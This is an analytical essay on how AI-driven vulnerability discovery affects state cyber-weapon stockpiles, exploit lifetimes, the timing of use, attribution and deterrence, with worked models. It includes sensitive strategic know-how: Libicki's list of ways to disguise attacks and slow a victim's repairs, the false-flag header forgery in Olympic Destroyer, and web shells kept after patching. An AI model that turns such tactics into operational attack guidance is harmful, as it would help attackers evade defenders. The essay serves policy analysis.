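The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that governments could have fewer flaws to exploit if technology companies use AI to find and fix them continuously (Ofonagoro, 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). Green's concern is with police and intelligence agencies that hack phones because they cannot break the encryption, but the same shortage would affect a military's reserve of exploits.

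Experts disagree about this. SC Media's *Cryptography expert* reports that some expect AI to help researchers find more complex flaws, and see new security features in devices as a bigger obstacle than AI. Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies that develop exploits for governments, shares Green's concern. She sees a gold rush in bugs now but expects scarcity to return fairly soon, according to Assodigitale's Italian summary of the debate (2026).

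The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* predicts nearly the reverse of Green. It argues that AI will make zero-days cheaper and quicker to find, making it easier for spyware companies to replace the ones they lose and for new companies to enter the market. Some spyware companies reportedly already kept several exploits and switched between them as patches came out. At least one case suggests that attackers are using AI to find zero-days. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google described the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped to develop. Google said it may have stopped a large attack by finding the exploit first.

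Green and the Atlantic Council could both be right, because attackers could find exploits faster but keep each one for less time. An agency that finds twice as many exploits as before, each lasting a fifth as long, will have fewer on hand at any moment. A spyware company can tolerate high turnover as long as it has one working exploit for each customer, but a retaliator needs many exploits to work on a day that its enemy chooses.

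How long an unused cyber weapon lasts may also change over time. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, DeSouza (2026) writes for Google that developers will eventually build AI bug-finding into their work, making code harder to exploit than ever, but that the transition will be riskier. During the transition, old software is full of flaws that both sides can now find. A reserve of weapons built then could be large, but most of it could stop working as developers patch those flaws.

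### Known flaws that stay open

If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, a retaliator might rely on known but unpatched vulnerabilities instead of secret ones. Some evidence supports this. The Times Leader cites a study that found companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of vulnerabilities known to be under attack in the previous year. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws. Before the recent surge, attackers had the most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure, according to *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024).

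Chang Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind some 70 per cent of websites. Researchers at a California security firm found the flaw with an OpenAI model in August 2026 and told PHP's developers, who worked on a fix in secret. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before the developers announced the fix. A week after the announcement, the United States had patched over a quarter of its exposed services, and China only 4 per cent. The same exploit would still have worked on a larger share of targets in China than in the United States, which illustrates Smeets's point that a weapon's life depends on the defender.

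Disclosure also helps attackers build weapons. Google found that most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from flaws that makers had already disclosed, and suggested that attackers may be using AI to work out which flaw a patch fixes. An AI agent made by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week.

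These delays help criminals more than a retaliator, because a criminal can attack anyone who has failed to patch, while a retaliator has to reach targets whose loss would deter a government. The retaliator would still find machines to attack, as happened after the Shadow Brokers leaks, but that government can patch its most important systems first. Even if no patch exists, operators can watch a vulnerable server closely or disconnect it, as some did when they took websites offline during the PHP episode. Other attackers may also use the flaw first and prompt a clean-up that removes the retaliator's access.

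### What nobody has measured again

The 2026 statistics count flaws that someone disclosed or that attackers used, so they do not include a new estimate of how long a stockpiled exploit lasts. An exploit in a government's reserve appears in neither count until someone else finds the flaw. To repeat the BUSBY study, researchers would need another private collection that records when each exploit was found and when it died.

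Suppose the doubling of disclosures during 2026 also doubled the risk that somebody would find the flaw behind a given exploit. If that risk is the same every year, the average life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and its chance of lasting five years would fall from 48 per cent to 23. The real effect could be larger, because AI seems especially likely to find the serious flaws that governments collect. It could be smaller if most of the newly disclosed flaws are ones that nobody would have wanted for a weapon.

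Counts of exploited zero-days are only indirect evidence of how long an unused one lasts. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. The monthly average rose from 8 in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that August alone had 22, and without that month the average would be about nine. Attackers evidently still had zero-days to use in the summer of 2026.

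Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two explanations for the modest rise. One is that AI may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet mature enough to find important new ones on a large scale. The other, which he considers less likely, is that states and brokers may be finding many zero-days with AI and keeping them secret. In that case, private stockpiles would be growing with little effect on the public count. A third possibility is that some owners are using exploits sooner because they expect to lose them, in which case heavier use would be a sign that exploits don't last as long.

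The owner of a stockpile knows more than the public because it can test its own exploits and see which ones fail. But it cannot see which flaws software makers are waiting to fix. An exploit might pass every test this week even though the maker has already written the patch that will disable it.

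## What does it cost to hold a cyber arsenal in reserve?

A state that keeps a cyber weapon for retaliation has to pay people to maintain it and to build a replacement when it fails. It also gives up whatever it could have gained by using the weapon sooner, and it leaves its own citizens exposed to the flaw the weapon exploits. The lost gains and the exposure are easy to overlook because, unlike salaries, they don't appear in a budget.

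### The price of waiting

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) quantifies the opportunities lost by holding a cyber weapon in reserve. In the model, the weapon's owner learns each year how much is at stake. The stakes might be low in a quiet year, moderate when a rival has technology worth stealing, and high in a war. The owner knows how often each level occurs but not when the next crisis will come, so it chooses a threshold, T, and uses the weapon in every year when the stakes, s, are at least T.

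The value of the weapon, V, depends on the threshold and on four other quantities:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.
- The gain, G(T), is the average stake in the years when the owner uses it.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today.

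In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects G(T) and keeps a weapon with an expected future value of wSV. In any other year it collects nothing, and the expected future value is wPV. Therefore:

V = Pr(s≥T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain V and dividing gives:

V = Pr(s≥T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T) w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, w is 0.9, and using the weapon halves its chance of survival, so a weapon with a P of 0.8 has an S of 0.4. An owner who uses the weapon whenever the stakes are 3 or more does so in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time. The top of the formula is then 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24, so the weapon is worth 5.77. If the owner saves it for a 6, the top is 1 and the bottom is 0.34, so the weapon is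 worth only 2.94. Saving the weapon for the highest stakes therefore cuts its value by about half.

The same calculation for other levels of persistence gives these values:

| Use the weapon at stakes of | P = 0.2 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.8 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 1.20 | 1.70 | 2.94 | 5.71 |
| 5 or more | 2.16 | 2.93 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 4 or more | 2.89 | 3.77 | 5.43 | 7.69 |
| 3 or more | 3.41 | 4.29 | 5.77 | 7.50 |
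| 2 or more | 3.72 | 4.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 1 or more | 3.85 | 4.52 | 5.47 | 6.36 |

An owner who saves the weapon for a 6 loses 69 per cent of its best value when P is 0.2, 49 per cent when P is 0.8, and 26 per cent when an unused weapon never decays. The 26 per cent loss occurs because a 6 comes up only once in six years on average and later gains count for less.

Decay also hurts a retaliator more than it hurts a spy. If persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a spy who can lower the threshold for using the weapon loses a third of its value, while a retaliator who must still wait for a 6 loses 59 per cent.

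The equation implies that, in any single year, the owner should use the weapon if the stakes exceed w(P − S)V, the future value that using it puts at risk. This threshold is about 2.1 in the main example, so the owner should use the weapon when the stakes are 3 but not when they are 2.

Axelrod and Iliev thought P, the yearly chance of survival, might be close to 1 for some exploits, because researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of certain browser flaws over three years. The early losses of BUSBY exploits, about 17 per cent a year, imply a lower P of roughly 0.83. A weapon that also needs working access and a working payload would have an even lower P.

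Retaliation is likely to have low stealth, since a power company notices a blackout at once. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.1, the best policy is worth 4.29, while saving the weapon for a 6 is worth 2.60, or 39 per cent less. The loss is smaller than in the main example because the owner could rarely have used the weapon twice anyway.

### When holding back pays

Axelrod and Iliev note that the most important international events matter far more than typical ones, and they suggest replacing the die's six equal steps with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4 as before, the best policy is to act on 8 or more, which is worth 20.3. Saving the weapon for a 32 is worth 15.7, so the loss from waiting for the top stake falls from 49 per cent with equal steps to 23 per cent.

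A weapon reserved for retaliation is kept for an even rarer event. Suppose each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a major war and otherwise a roll of the original die. If the weapon has a persistence of 0.8, its owner should hold it back even on a 6 only if using it in the war would be worth more than about 470. With a persistence of 0.2, that threshold rises to about 5,500.

Those numbers leave out the main purpose of a deterrent, which is to prevent a war while it sits idle. The model counts a gain only when the owner uses the weapon. If the weapon brings a benefit of d in every year that it works and goes unused, never using it is worth d/(1 − wP). With a persistence of 0.8, never using it is better than using it when the roll is a 6, as long as d is above about 2.6, which is less than the average roll of 3.5. With a persistence of 0.2, d has to be above 5.4.

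The case for a cyber reserve therefore depends much more on whether it deters attacks than on what it would achieve in a war. How long a weapon keeps working matters less if the enemy cannot tell when it has failed, because the enemy may still be deterred by a weapon that no longer works.

Axelrod and Iliev also give an example from trade of a country using a resource too soon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which then supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped selling these metals abroad. Japan released the captain within three days, then joined the United States and others in paying for production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used a highly persistent resource with very little stealth on a minor dispute. But China was able to use rare-earth exports as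 leverage again in its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, so the loss was less lasting than they expected.

### Adding the cost of getting caught

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that this model never properly defines the stakes, and that politicians tend to regard every situation as high-stakes. They also criticize it for treating each year's stakes as unrelated to the previous year's, and for having no separate term for the harm an attacker suffers when the victim discovers the attack. Their example of such harm is the diplomatic damage after Germany learned of the alleged American tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

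This version of the model drops the threshold and solves for the best date to use the weapon. The owner gains G in each period while the weapon stays hidden and loses L in each period after the victim finds it. If those amounts are constant or shrink at a steady rate, the best policy is to use the weapon immediately or never.

Suppose a weapon gains its owner 5 units a year while hidden and loses the owner 2 a year after discovery. Its stealth is 0.8 and w is 0.9. The expected gains are 17.9 and the expected losses are 12.9, so the owner should use it now. If the loss after discovery is 3 a year, the expected losses rise to 19.3 and the owner should never use it.

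The published formula oddly multiplies only the first gain, and not later gains and losses, by the chance that the weapon survived the wait. If this is corrected, the rule still holds when gains and losses are constant. A delay of t years then multiplies the whole total by (wP)^t, which shrinks the net gain from an attack but cannot turn a net loss into a gain.

Paulson and Griffin also let the gains rise or fall at random from one period to the next. They ran 10,000 simulations over ten periods and recorded the best date in each. The best date was usually the last one when the gains moved in small steps and usually near the start when they moved in large steps. These dates are of limited use to an owner because the researchers chose them after seeing how each simulation turned out.

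Neither model includes an enemy who responds. Axelrod and Iliev say an analysis of deterrence would need one, and Paulson and Griffin also leave modeling the enemy to future work.

### How many weapons a reserve needs

A state can compensate for decay by holding spares. In the illustrative figures below, a state starts with ten weapons and needs five. The weapons are assumed to fail independently, each with a constant risk of failure, so a weapon's chance of lasting a year is e^(−1/L), where L is its mean life in years.

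| Mean life of a weapon | Chance that one works after a year | Chance that at least five of ten work | New weapons needed each year to keep ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (the BUSBY average) | 87% | 99.9% | 1.45 |
| 3.5 years | 75% | 98% | 2.9 |
| 1.4 years (exploits BUSBY bought from others) | 49% | 60% | 7.1 |
| 6 months (a guess, not a measurement) | 14% | 0.6% | 20 |

Halving the average life of the weapons, as in the earlier example of doubled discovery, would do little harm to the reserve, but cutting it to six months would ruin the reserve unless the state kept building. To have a 99 per cent chance of at least five working weapons after a year without replacements, a state would need to start with nine if they lasted 6.9 years on average, and 82 if they lasted six months.

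Tierney and colleagues estimated that the US Marine Corps would have to spend about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because they were unsure how long vulnerabilities would last and how complex the weapons would be. A great power can easily afford even the upper figure, but an arsenal able to threaten a whole country would need many more than five weapons. The estimate also predates the AI bug-finding of 2026.

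The calculation is also valid only if any five of the ten weapons would be enough. If each weapon works against a different target, and deterrence depends on one particular power grid, the chance of still being able to strike that grid after a year is at most 87 per cent.

Spares can't protect an arsenal against a weakness that all its weapons share. Suppose all the weapons use the same code to hide from antivirus software, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that somebody exposes it. With ten long-lived weapons, this risk lowers the chance of having at least five usable weapons after a year from 99.9 to 89.9 per cent. Having a thousand weapons would raise that chance only to 90 per cent, so the state would do better to spend its money on a second way of hiding them.

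### How quickly an owner can replace its losses

A state that could build new weapons quickly after an attack would need fewer in stock. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. They finished 71 per cent of the exploits within a month and almost a third within a week, but one in ten took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a few spare vulnerabilities might be enough, and that a serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

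These times start after a researcher has found a flaw, and they do not include getting into a network or writing a payload for its machines. If short lifetimes forced a state to replace 20 weapons a year, it would have to finish one about every 18 days, and a single developer working at BUSBY's median pace would fall behind.

In the first months of 2026, AI models could seldom write exploits that worked against real targets. The security researcher Chauvin (2026), in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, judges that they became very good at it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He expects AI exploit writing to help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders can use it to prove that a reported flaw is serious. About 4,000 vulnerabilities received a critical rating in 2025, but CISA added only about 240 to its list of vulnerabilities under attack. Chauvin thinks attackers left the rest alone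 mostly because they lacked the time to exploit them.

Finding flaws has become faster too. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reports Mandiant's claim that its AI system found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days during a single investigation. Even a tenth of that rate would shorten the search that precedes the 22 days.

Finding exploits faster does not guarantee a larger reserve, because defenders are searching too. Chauvin describes an attacker's arsenal as the flaws the attacker has found minus those that defenders have also found. In the past, each side examined only a small part of the world's code, so they rarely found the same flaws. He guesses that Mythos and earlier tools have now found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code that Mythos reviewed. If defenders eventually find them all, attackers will have no zero-days left.

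A simple calculation shows how uneven the path could be. Suppose a product has 100 severe flaws, both sides search independently, and the maker promptly fixes whatever defenders find:

| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker has |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 75% | about 19 |
| 95% | about 5 |

The attacker's stock grows until each side finds half of the flaws, and shrinks after that. When each side finds 75 per cent, the attacker still has twice its starting stock. These results assume that the two searches are independent, but Chauvin suspects that two sides using the same AI model on the same code would find many of the same flaws. If they found exactly the same 75, the attacker would have none left. A state that wants a lasting reserve therefore has reason to search with tools that its enemies and the software makers do not have.

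Fast replacement matters more for cyber retaliation than it would for nuclear retaliation, because the victim can usually wait before striking back. A state that has lost its exploits but kept its developers and AI models could rebuild its arsenal over the following weeks. It would still have to use the new exploits to break into networks whose owners were now expecting an attack.

### The flaws a government leaves open at home

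A flaw that a government saves for retaliation usually leaves computers in its own country exposed as well. American agencies weigh this risk in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where they decide either to disclose a flaw so that its maker can fix it or to keep it secret for use against adversaries. The National Security Council oversees the process, which was classified until the government published a charter in 2017 (Defense Daily, *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*).

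The BUSBY study seemed to favour keeping flaws secret. If others rarely find the same flaw and it would otherwise last for years, disclosing it protects the public from only a small danger and deprives the government of a long-lasting weapon. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (2017) argued that under those conditions, participants in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) would seldom vote to disclose flaws from the NSA's stockpile, even if they acted in good faith. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two critics cited in the article, doubted that the process could settle such technical and operational questions at all.

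AI weakens the argument for keeping vulnerabilities secret by making it more likely that others will find them too. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argue that because AI will discover so many vulnerabilities, the United States must change how it decides which ones to retain. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updating that process and investing more in the public vulnerability catalogues.

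A US federal initiative called Gold Eagle coordinates the validation, disclosure and fixing of software flaws found by AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. An earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*, from June 2026, described plans for a federal clearinghouse for such flaws. The more effective these programmes are, the sooner they will disable exploits in every country's reserve, including America's.

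The die example suggests that flaws held for retaliation should be among the first given up. When persistence falls, an agency that spies every week can still get most of a flaw's value before somebody else finds it, while a retaliator that waits for a war probably cannot. The public is exposed to the same flaw in either case. Shorter lifetimes do mean that a reserve needs more flaws, as its defenders could argue, but keeping more increases the risk to the public just as the benefit from each flaw is falling. The argument is therefore persuasive only if the reserve prevents attacks.

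### Saving something for later blows

A retaliator that fires everything at once cannot threaten further punishment, but it may be unable to hold much in reserve. Libicki argues that the faster and harder a state attacks, the fewer good vulnerabilities it has left, so there may be a limit to the damage that even an intense cyberwar can do to the most important systems. Attacks on ordinary users' machines are easier to repeat because people keep falling for tricks, but they do less harm.

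Holding back also exposes the remaining weapons to a more alert enemy. Libicki expects that once fighting starts, the owners of all systems will pay more attention to security, even if their own systems haven't been attacked. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, using one weapon lowers the persistence of the others. Libicki therefore sees no good operational reason to hold weapons back. But if the conflict is confined to cyberspace, he sees "every good strategic reason not to" strike with everything at once, since an attacker that has already done all the damage it can has little left to bargain with.

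He proposes several ways to slow down the victim's repairs:

- Cause errors that look like ordinary software failures.
- Probe the target in ways that let its defenders believe they have won, so that they change less.
- Attack flaws specific to one system, because a patch for a common flaw protects many other targets.
- Choose victims who are unlikely to tell others what happened.
- Use the exploits that will expire soonest and save the rest.
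- Use flaws that only a painstaking search would reveal, such as code planted in a supplier's product months or years before.
- Choose attacks that the victim cannot stop simply by disconnecting a machine.

Libicki admits that these suggestions are hard to carry out, and some suit an attacker better than a retaliator. If punishment looks like a software failure, the target may not realise it is being punished. Using the exploits that will expire soonest requires predicting which ones will, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted this. Programmes such as Gold Eagle make it harder to find victims who will keep quiet about an attack. Attacking system-specific flaws is the most useful suggestion for a reserve, since it also reduces the risk that one patch will disable many weapons.

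### Does decay tempt owners to strike early?

If cyber weapons lose value while held in reserve, their owners may want to use them soon. Axelrod and Iliev predict that more effort to find vulnerabilities will make unused weapons less likely to keep working, so owners will use them sooner and for lower stakes. Criminals already have little reason to wait, because stolen credit cards are worth about the same every year. Demand for spyware is also steady, and the Atlantic Council notes that spyware companies overtook states in Google's 2025 count of groups exploiting zero-days.

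Both models are meant to explain Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It sped them up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. Axelrod and Iliev argue that its persistence was low because it relied on four zero-days, that its stealth was good, and that the stakes were very high. Under those conditions, their model predicts immediate use, which is apparently what happened.

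The assumption about persistence is reasonable. If Stuxnet needed all four exploits and each had the 17 per cent yearly risk of loss implied by BUSBY's early losses, the chance that all four would last a year was about 47 per cent. But we cannot conclude from this case that decay caused the early use. Either high stakes or good stealth could explain it, and Iran's progress towards a bomb also set a deadline, since delaying its programme would be worth much less once Iran had enough enriched uranium.

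Paulson and Griffin assign Stuxnet a persistence of 0.2, a stealth of 0.8, a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, and also find that immediate use was best. When they let the gains vary more, immediate use was best in only about 35 per cent of simulations. Both papers use numbers chosen after the outcome was known.

The mass exploitation of Microsoft Exchange in 2021 looks more like a rush to use flaws before they were patched. Exchange is software that organizations use to run their own email. In January 2021 intruders began using previously unknown flaws in it against a small number of victims. Outside researchers had told Microsoft about some of the flaws, and the company was preparing a patch. In the last days of February the intruders began breaking into large numbers of servers around the world. Microsoft released the patch on 2 March and blamed the first intrusions on a group it called Hafnium,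 which it described as state-sponsored and based in China.

The timing fits the model well. As the patch approached, the persistence of the exploits fell towards zero, so there was less reason to save them for better targets. But there is no public proof that the intruders knew when the patch was coming. The security firm ESET found that several groups were already using the flaws before the patch's release, so each may have hurried because it feared the others would attract attention.

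The intruders left small programs called web shells on many of the servers, which let them return after the owners had installed the patch. This turned exploits that were about to expire into access that might last longer. A retaliator facing a patch could preserve its reserve the same way without damaging anything, but with a greater risk that the target would find the intrusion and mistake it for the start of an attack.

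Neither Stuxnet nor the Exchange intrusions were attempts to preempt an enemy's strike. A state preempts because it expects the enemy to attack, whereas it uses an expiring exploit because its own weapon is about to fail, whatever the enemy intends. Decay does not increase h, the advantage of surprise in Schelling's game, because using an exploit before it expires does not protect its owner from the enemy's weapons. Decay may make the enemy more likely to attack without good reason, but if h is only 0.1, the probability of such an attack must exceed 0.9 before either side does better by attacking.

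Decay also cannot make a bad attack worthwhile. Under Paulson and Griffin's rule, the owner should let a weapon expire if using it would do the owner more harm than good. A government is unlikely to black out a rival's capital merely because the gateway it planned to use will get a patch next week. A government caught spying faces much milder consequences than one that attacks, so the pressure to use expiring exploits is more likely to produce a wave of intrusions than a war. That pressure is weaker still when the owner can build another exploit in a few days and so loses little by letting one lapse.

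The danger is greater when a cyberattack would begin a conventional war. An exploit that could blind an enemy's air defences for one night gives its owner an advantage in striking first, but the advantage would end once the enemy patched the flaw. A state already considering war would therefore have a reason to start it before the patch arrived.

Decay puts the most pressure on the victim of a first strike. Suppose the victim has ten weapons left, and a general alarm cuts their mean life to 30 days because the attacker and its companies search their networks and install every available patch. If the victim spends those 30 days working out who attacked it, the chance that at least five of the ten still work is only 29 per cent.

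## Can the victim identify the attacker in time to retaliate?

The victim of a cyberattack has to work out who was responsible from evidence that the attacker may have hidden or forged. Thirty days would be quick for such an investigation. In four prominent cases between 2014 and 2022, governments took 25 to 233 days to publicly accuse another state, though officials often reached a conclusion sooner.

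### How investigators name an attacker

Establishing who carried out an attack, with enough confidence to act on it, is called attribution. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the common view that it is a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They describe a gradual reduction of uncertainty at three levels. After a blackout at the power company described earlier, the work might divide like this:

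| Level | Question | Evidence at the power company |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | The flaw in the gateway, the implant's code, the servers that sent it commands |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it? | The weeks of preparation, the knowledge of breaker controllers, similar intrusions elsewhere |
| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why? | Intercepted messages, informants, a dispute in which the blackout helps one side |

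Conclusions lower in the table are usually less certain. Engineers can show from the logs how the intruders got in, but the motive is a hypothesis that analysts have to test. The work can also start with an intelligence report or a political crisis, which may make officials suspicious before anyone finds a technical trace, or even before the attack begins.

Rid and Buchanan argue that good attribution requires time and a wide range of skills, and that how much effort a victim makes depends largely on the damage. A company may ignore a break-in that did no obvious harm, whereas a government would assign every investigator it could find to a national blackout. The largest attacks should therefore be the easiest to attribute, although evidence of the attacker's quiet preparations may have disappeared before the investigation begins.

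### How long governments have taken

Attribution fails less often than its reputation suggests. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, calls it a tedious process but says that much of the significant activity has been attributed. These are the dates for the four cases, counting SolarWinds from its disclosure because the victims had not noticed it before:

| Case | Attack or disclosure | When officials reportedly knew | Public accusation | Days to accusation |
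|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | By 18 December | The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | November 2017 | Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military on 15 February 2018 | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | Within days | The United States named Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | By 24 March | The United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia on 10 May 2022 | 75 |

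The dates in the third column come from press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, so they are less reliable than the others. They still suggest that the date of a public accusation is a poor guide to when a government identified the attacker. After the attack on Viasat's satellite network, which was used in Ukraine, American officials had reportedly concluded who was responsible about seven weeks before they announced it.

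NotPetya was data-destroying malware disguised as ransomware, and it spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within four days. The CIA reportedly reached the same conclusion with high confidence in November, and the US government publicly blamed Russia about three months later. In the SolarWinds espionage operation, intruders hid code in updates to widely used network software. American agencies called it "likely Russian in origin" 23 days after its disclosure, but the tampered updates had been going out since the previous March. An investigation cannot start until somebody notices the intrusion, though a victim would notice a blackout immediately.

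A government can retaliate based on what it knows privately, but it may need to convince allies and its own public first. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) report in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* that after hackers stole and leaked Sony's internal emails, outside experts doubted the case against North Korea until the FBI released more evidence. Convincing them is harder when the evidence comes from secret sources, because the government would have to expose those sources to prove its case.

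None of the four cases was a crippling first strike, so the victims did not need to identify the attacker quickly. A government under heavier attack would probably reach a conclusion faster, but that conclusion might be wrong. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The traffic came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

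### Planted evidence

An attacker can deliberately mislead investigators. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the games' computer systems. Some of its code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and the attackers used North Korean internet addresses.

Somebody must have copied a header into Olympic Destroyer to incriminate Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden header in each program they build, recording which versions of the tools the programmer used. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from an earlier Lazarus program, which seemed to be an especially strong clue, but researchers at Kaspersky Lab found that the rest of the code came from newer tools than the header indicated.

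American officials were privately blaming Russian military intelligence within about two weeks of the attack, according to the Washington Post, but the United States did not charge Russian officers until October 2020. The forgery therefore seems to have fooled American intelligence only briefly, if at all, and may have had little to do with the delay in bringing charges. But a victim that had to decide within days, using only technical evidence, could have retaliated against North Korea instead.

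AI may make it easier for attackers to imitate other groups. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents could imitate the habits of known state groups fairly closely. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves the overall effect on attribution open, since AI can also help investigators sift large amounts of evidence.

### When it pays to accuse

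A government that knows who attacked it does not have to say so. Syria, for example, did not at first acknowledge that Israel had bombed a nuclear facility Syria was building. Edwards and colleagues use a model they call the blame game to explain why governments stay silent in such cases.

One state, A, decides whether to attack another, B, and B decides whether to blame A. In this model, blame includes any punishment that follows. A may be vulnerable, which means that blame will hurt it, or not. B may know which is the case, or may have to guess. The payoffs are as follows:

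- A gains G by attacking.
- If B blames a vulnerable A, A loses l and B gains g.
- If B guesses wrongly and blames an A that it cannot hurt, B pays C, for example in lost reputation or because A strikes back.
- If an uncertain B does nothing, it pays n, which includes public anger at its inaction.

Suppose B believes there is a probability v that A is vulnerable. Blaming A is then worth vg − (1 − v)C on average, and silence is worth −n. B should blame A if:

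v > (C − n)/(g + C)

With g = 4, C = 6 and n = 1, B should blame A if it is more than 50 per cent sure that A is vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Edwards and colleagues think such pressure helps explain why the United States accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

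If A is vulnerable and B is not confident enough to blame A on a guess, A should attack only if k, the chance that B will find out enough to identify it, is below G/l, where G is A's gain from attacking and l is its loss if B retaliates. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 8, A holds back if k is above 25 per cent. The loss depends on what B can still do to A. If B's reserve decays during the investigation and l falls from 8 to 4, k has to exceed 50 per cent to deter the attack. If l falls below 2, A should attack even if it is certain to be identified.

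In the model, good attribution cannot make up for a retaliatory reserve that no longer works, because an attacker has no reason to fear being identified if B cannot hurt it.

Edwards and colleagues say that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. That is true when the attacker is invulnerable, but it fits poorly with their conditions for a vulnerable attacker, which holds back once it thinks the victim is likely enough to identify it. They also warn that a state with poor attribution may attack first if it thinks its rival is hard to hurt, since it expects to be a victim anyway. In that case, they favour better attribution on both sides.

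### Hiding behind another suspect

The blame game has only one suspect, but a real victim usually has several, and punishing the wrong one does harm. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies how several potential attackers affect one another. When one becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less. The others then expect less punishment and attack more often.

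Their example uses real countries, but the numbers are invented. Iran is the possible victim, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each period there is an equal chance that Israel can attack, that Saudi Arabia can, or that neither can. Iran may find nothing, or it may find one of two kinds of evidence:

| Attacker | Iran finds nothing | Evidence suggesting Israel | Evidence suggesting Saudi Arabia |
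|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. An attacker loses 1 if Iran retaliates against it. Israel gains 1 from an attack 80 per cent of the time and 0.5 otherwise, while Saudi Arabia gains 1 half the time and 0.25 otherwise.

At first, deterrence partly works. Iran is 76 per cent sure that Israel is guilty when the evidence points to Israel, and certain that Saudi Arabia is guilty when it points to Saudi Arabia. Israel therefore faces a two-thirds chance of retaliation and Saudi Arabia a one-third chance. Each attacks when its gain is 1 and holds back when its gain is smaller. Iran suffers an attack in 43 per cent of periods.

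Now suppose Iran buys better sensors and detects every Israeli attack. The attacks it used to miss now produce the evidence that suggests Saudi Arabia. The rest follows step by step:

1. Evidence suggesting Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive. It now leaves a 62 per cent chance that Israel was responsible and a 38 per cent chance that Saudi Arabia was, so Iran punishes neither.
2. Saudi Arabia no longer has any retaliation to fear, and attacks whenever it can.
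3. Some of those extra attacks produce the evidence that suggests Israel. Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt drops from 76 per cent to 62, and it stops retaliating against Israel too.
4. Israel also begins to attack whenever it can, and Iran suffers an attack in 67 per cent of periods.

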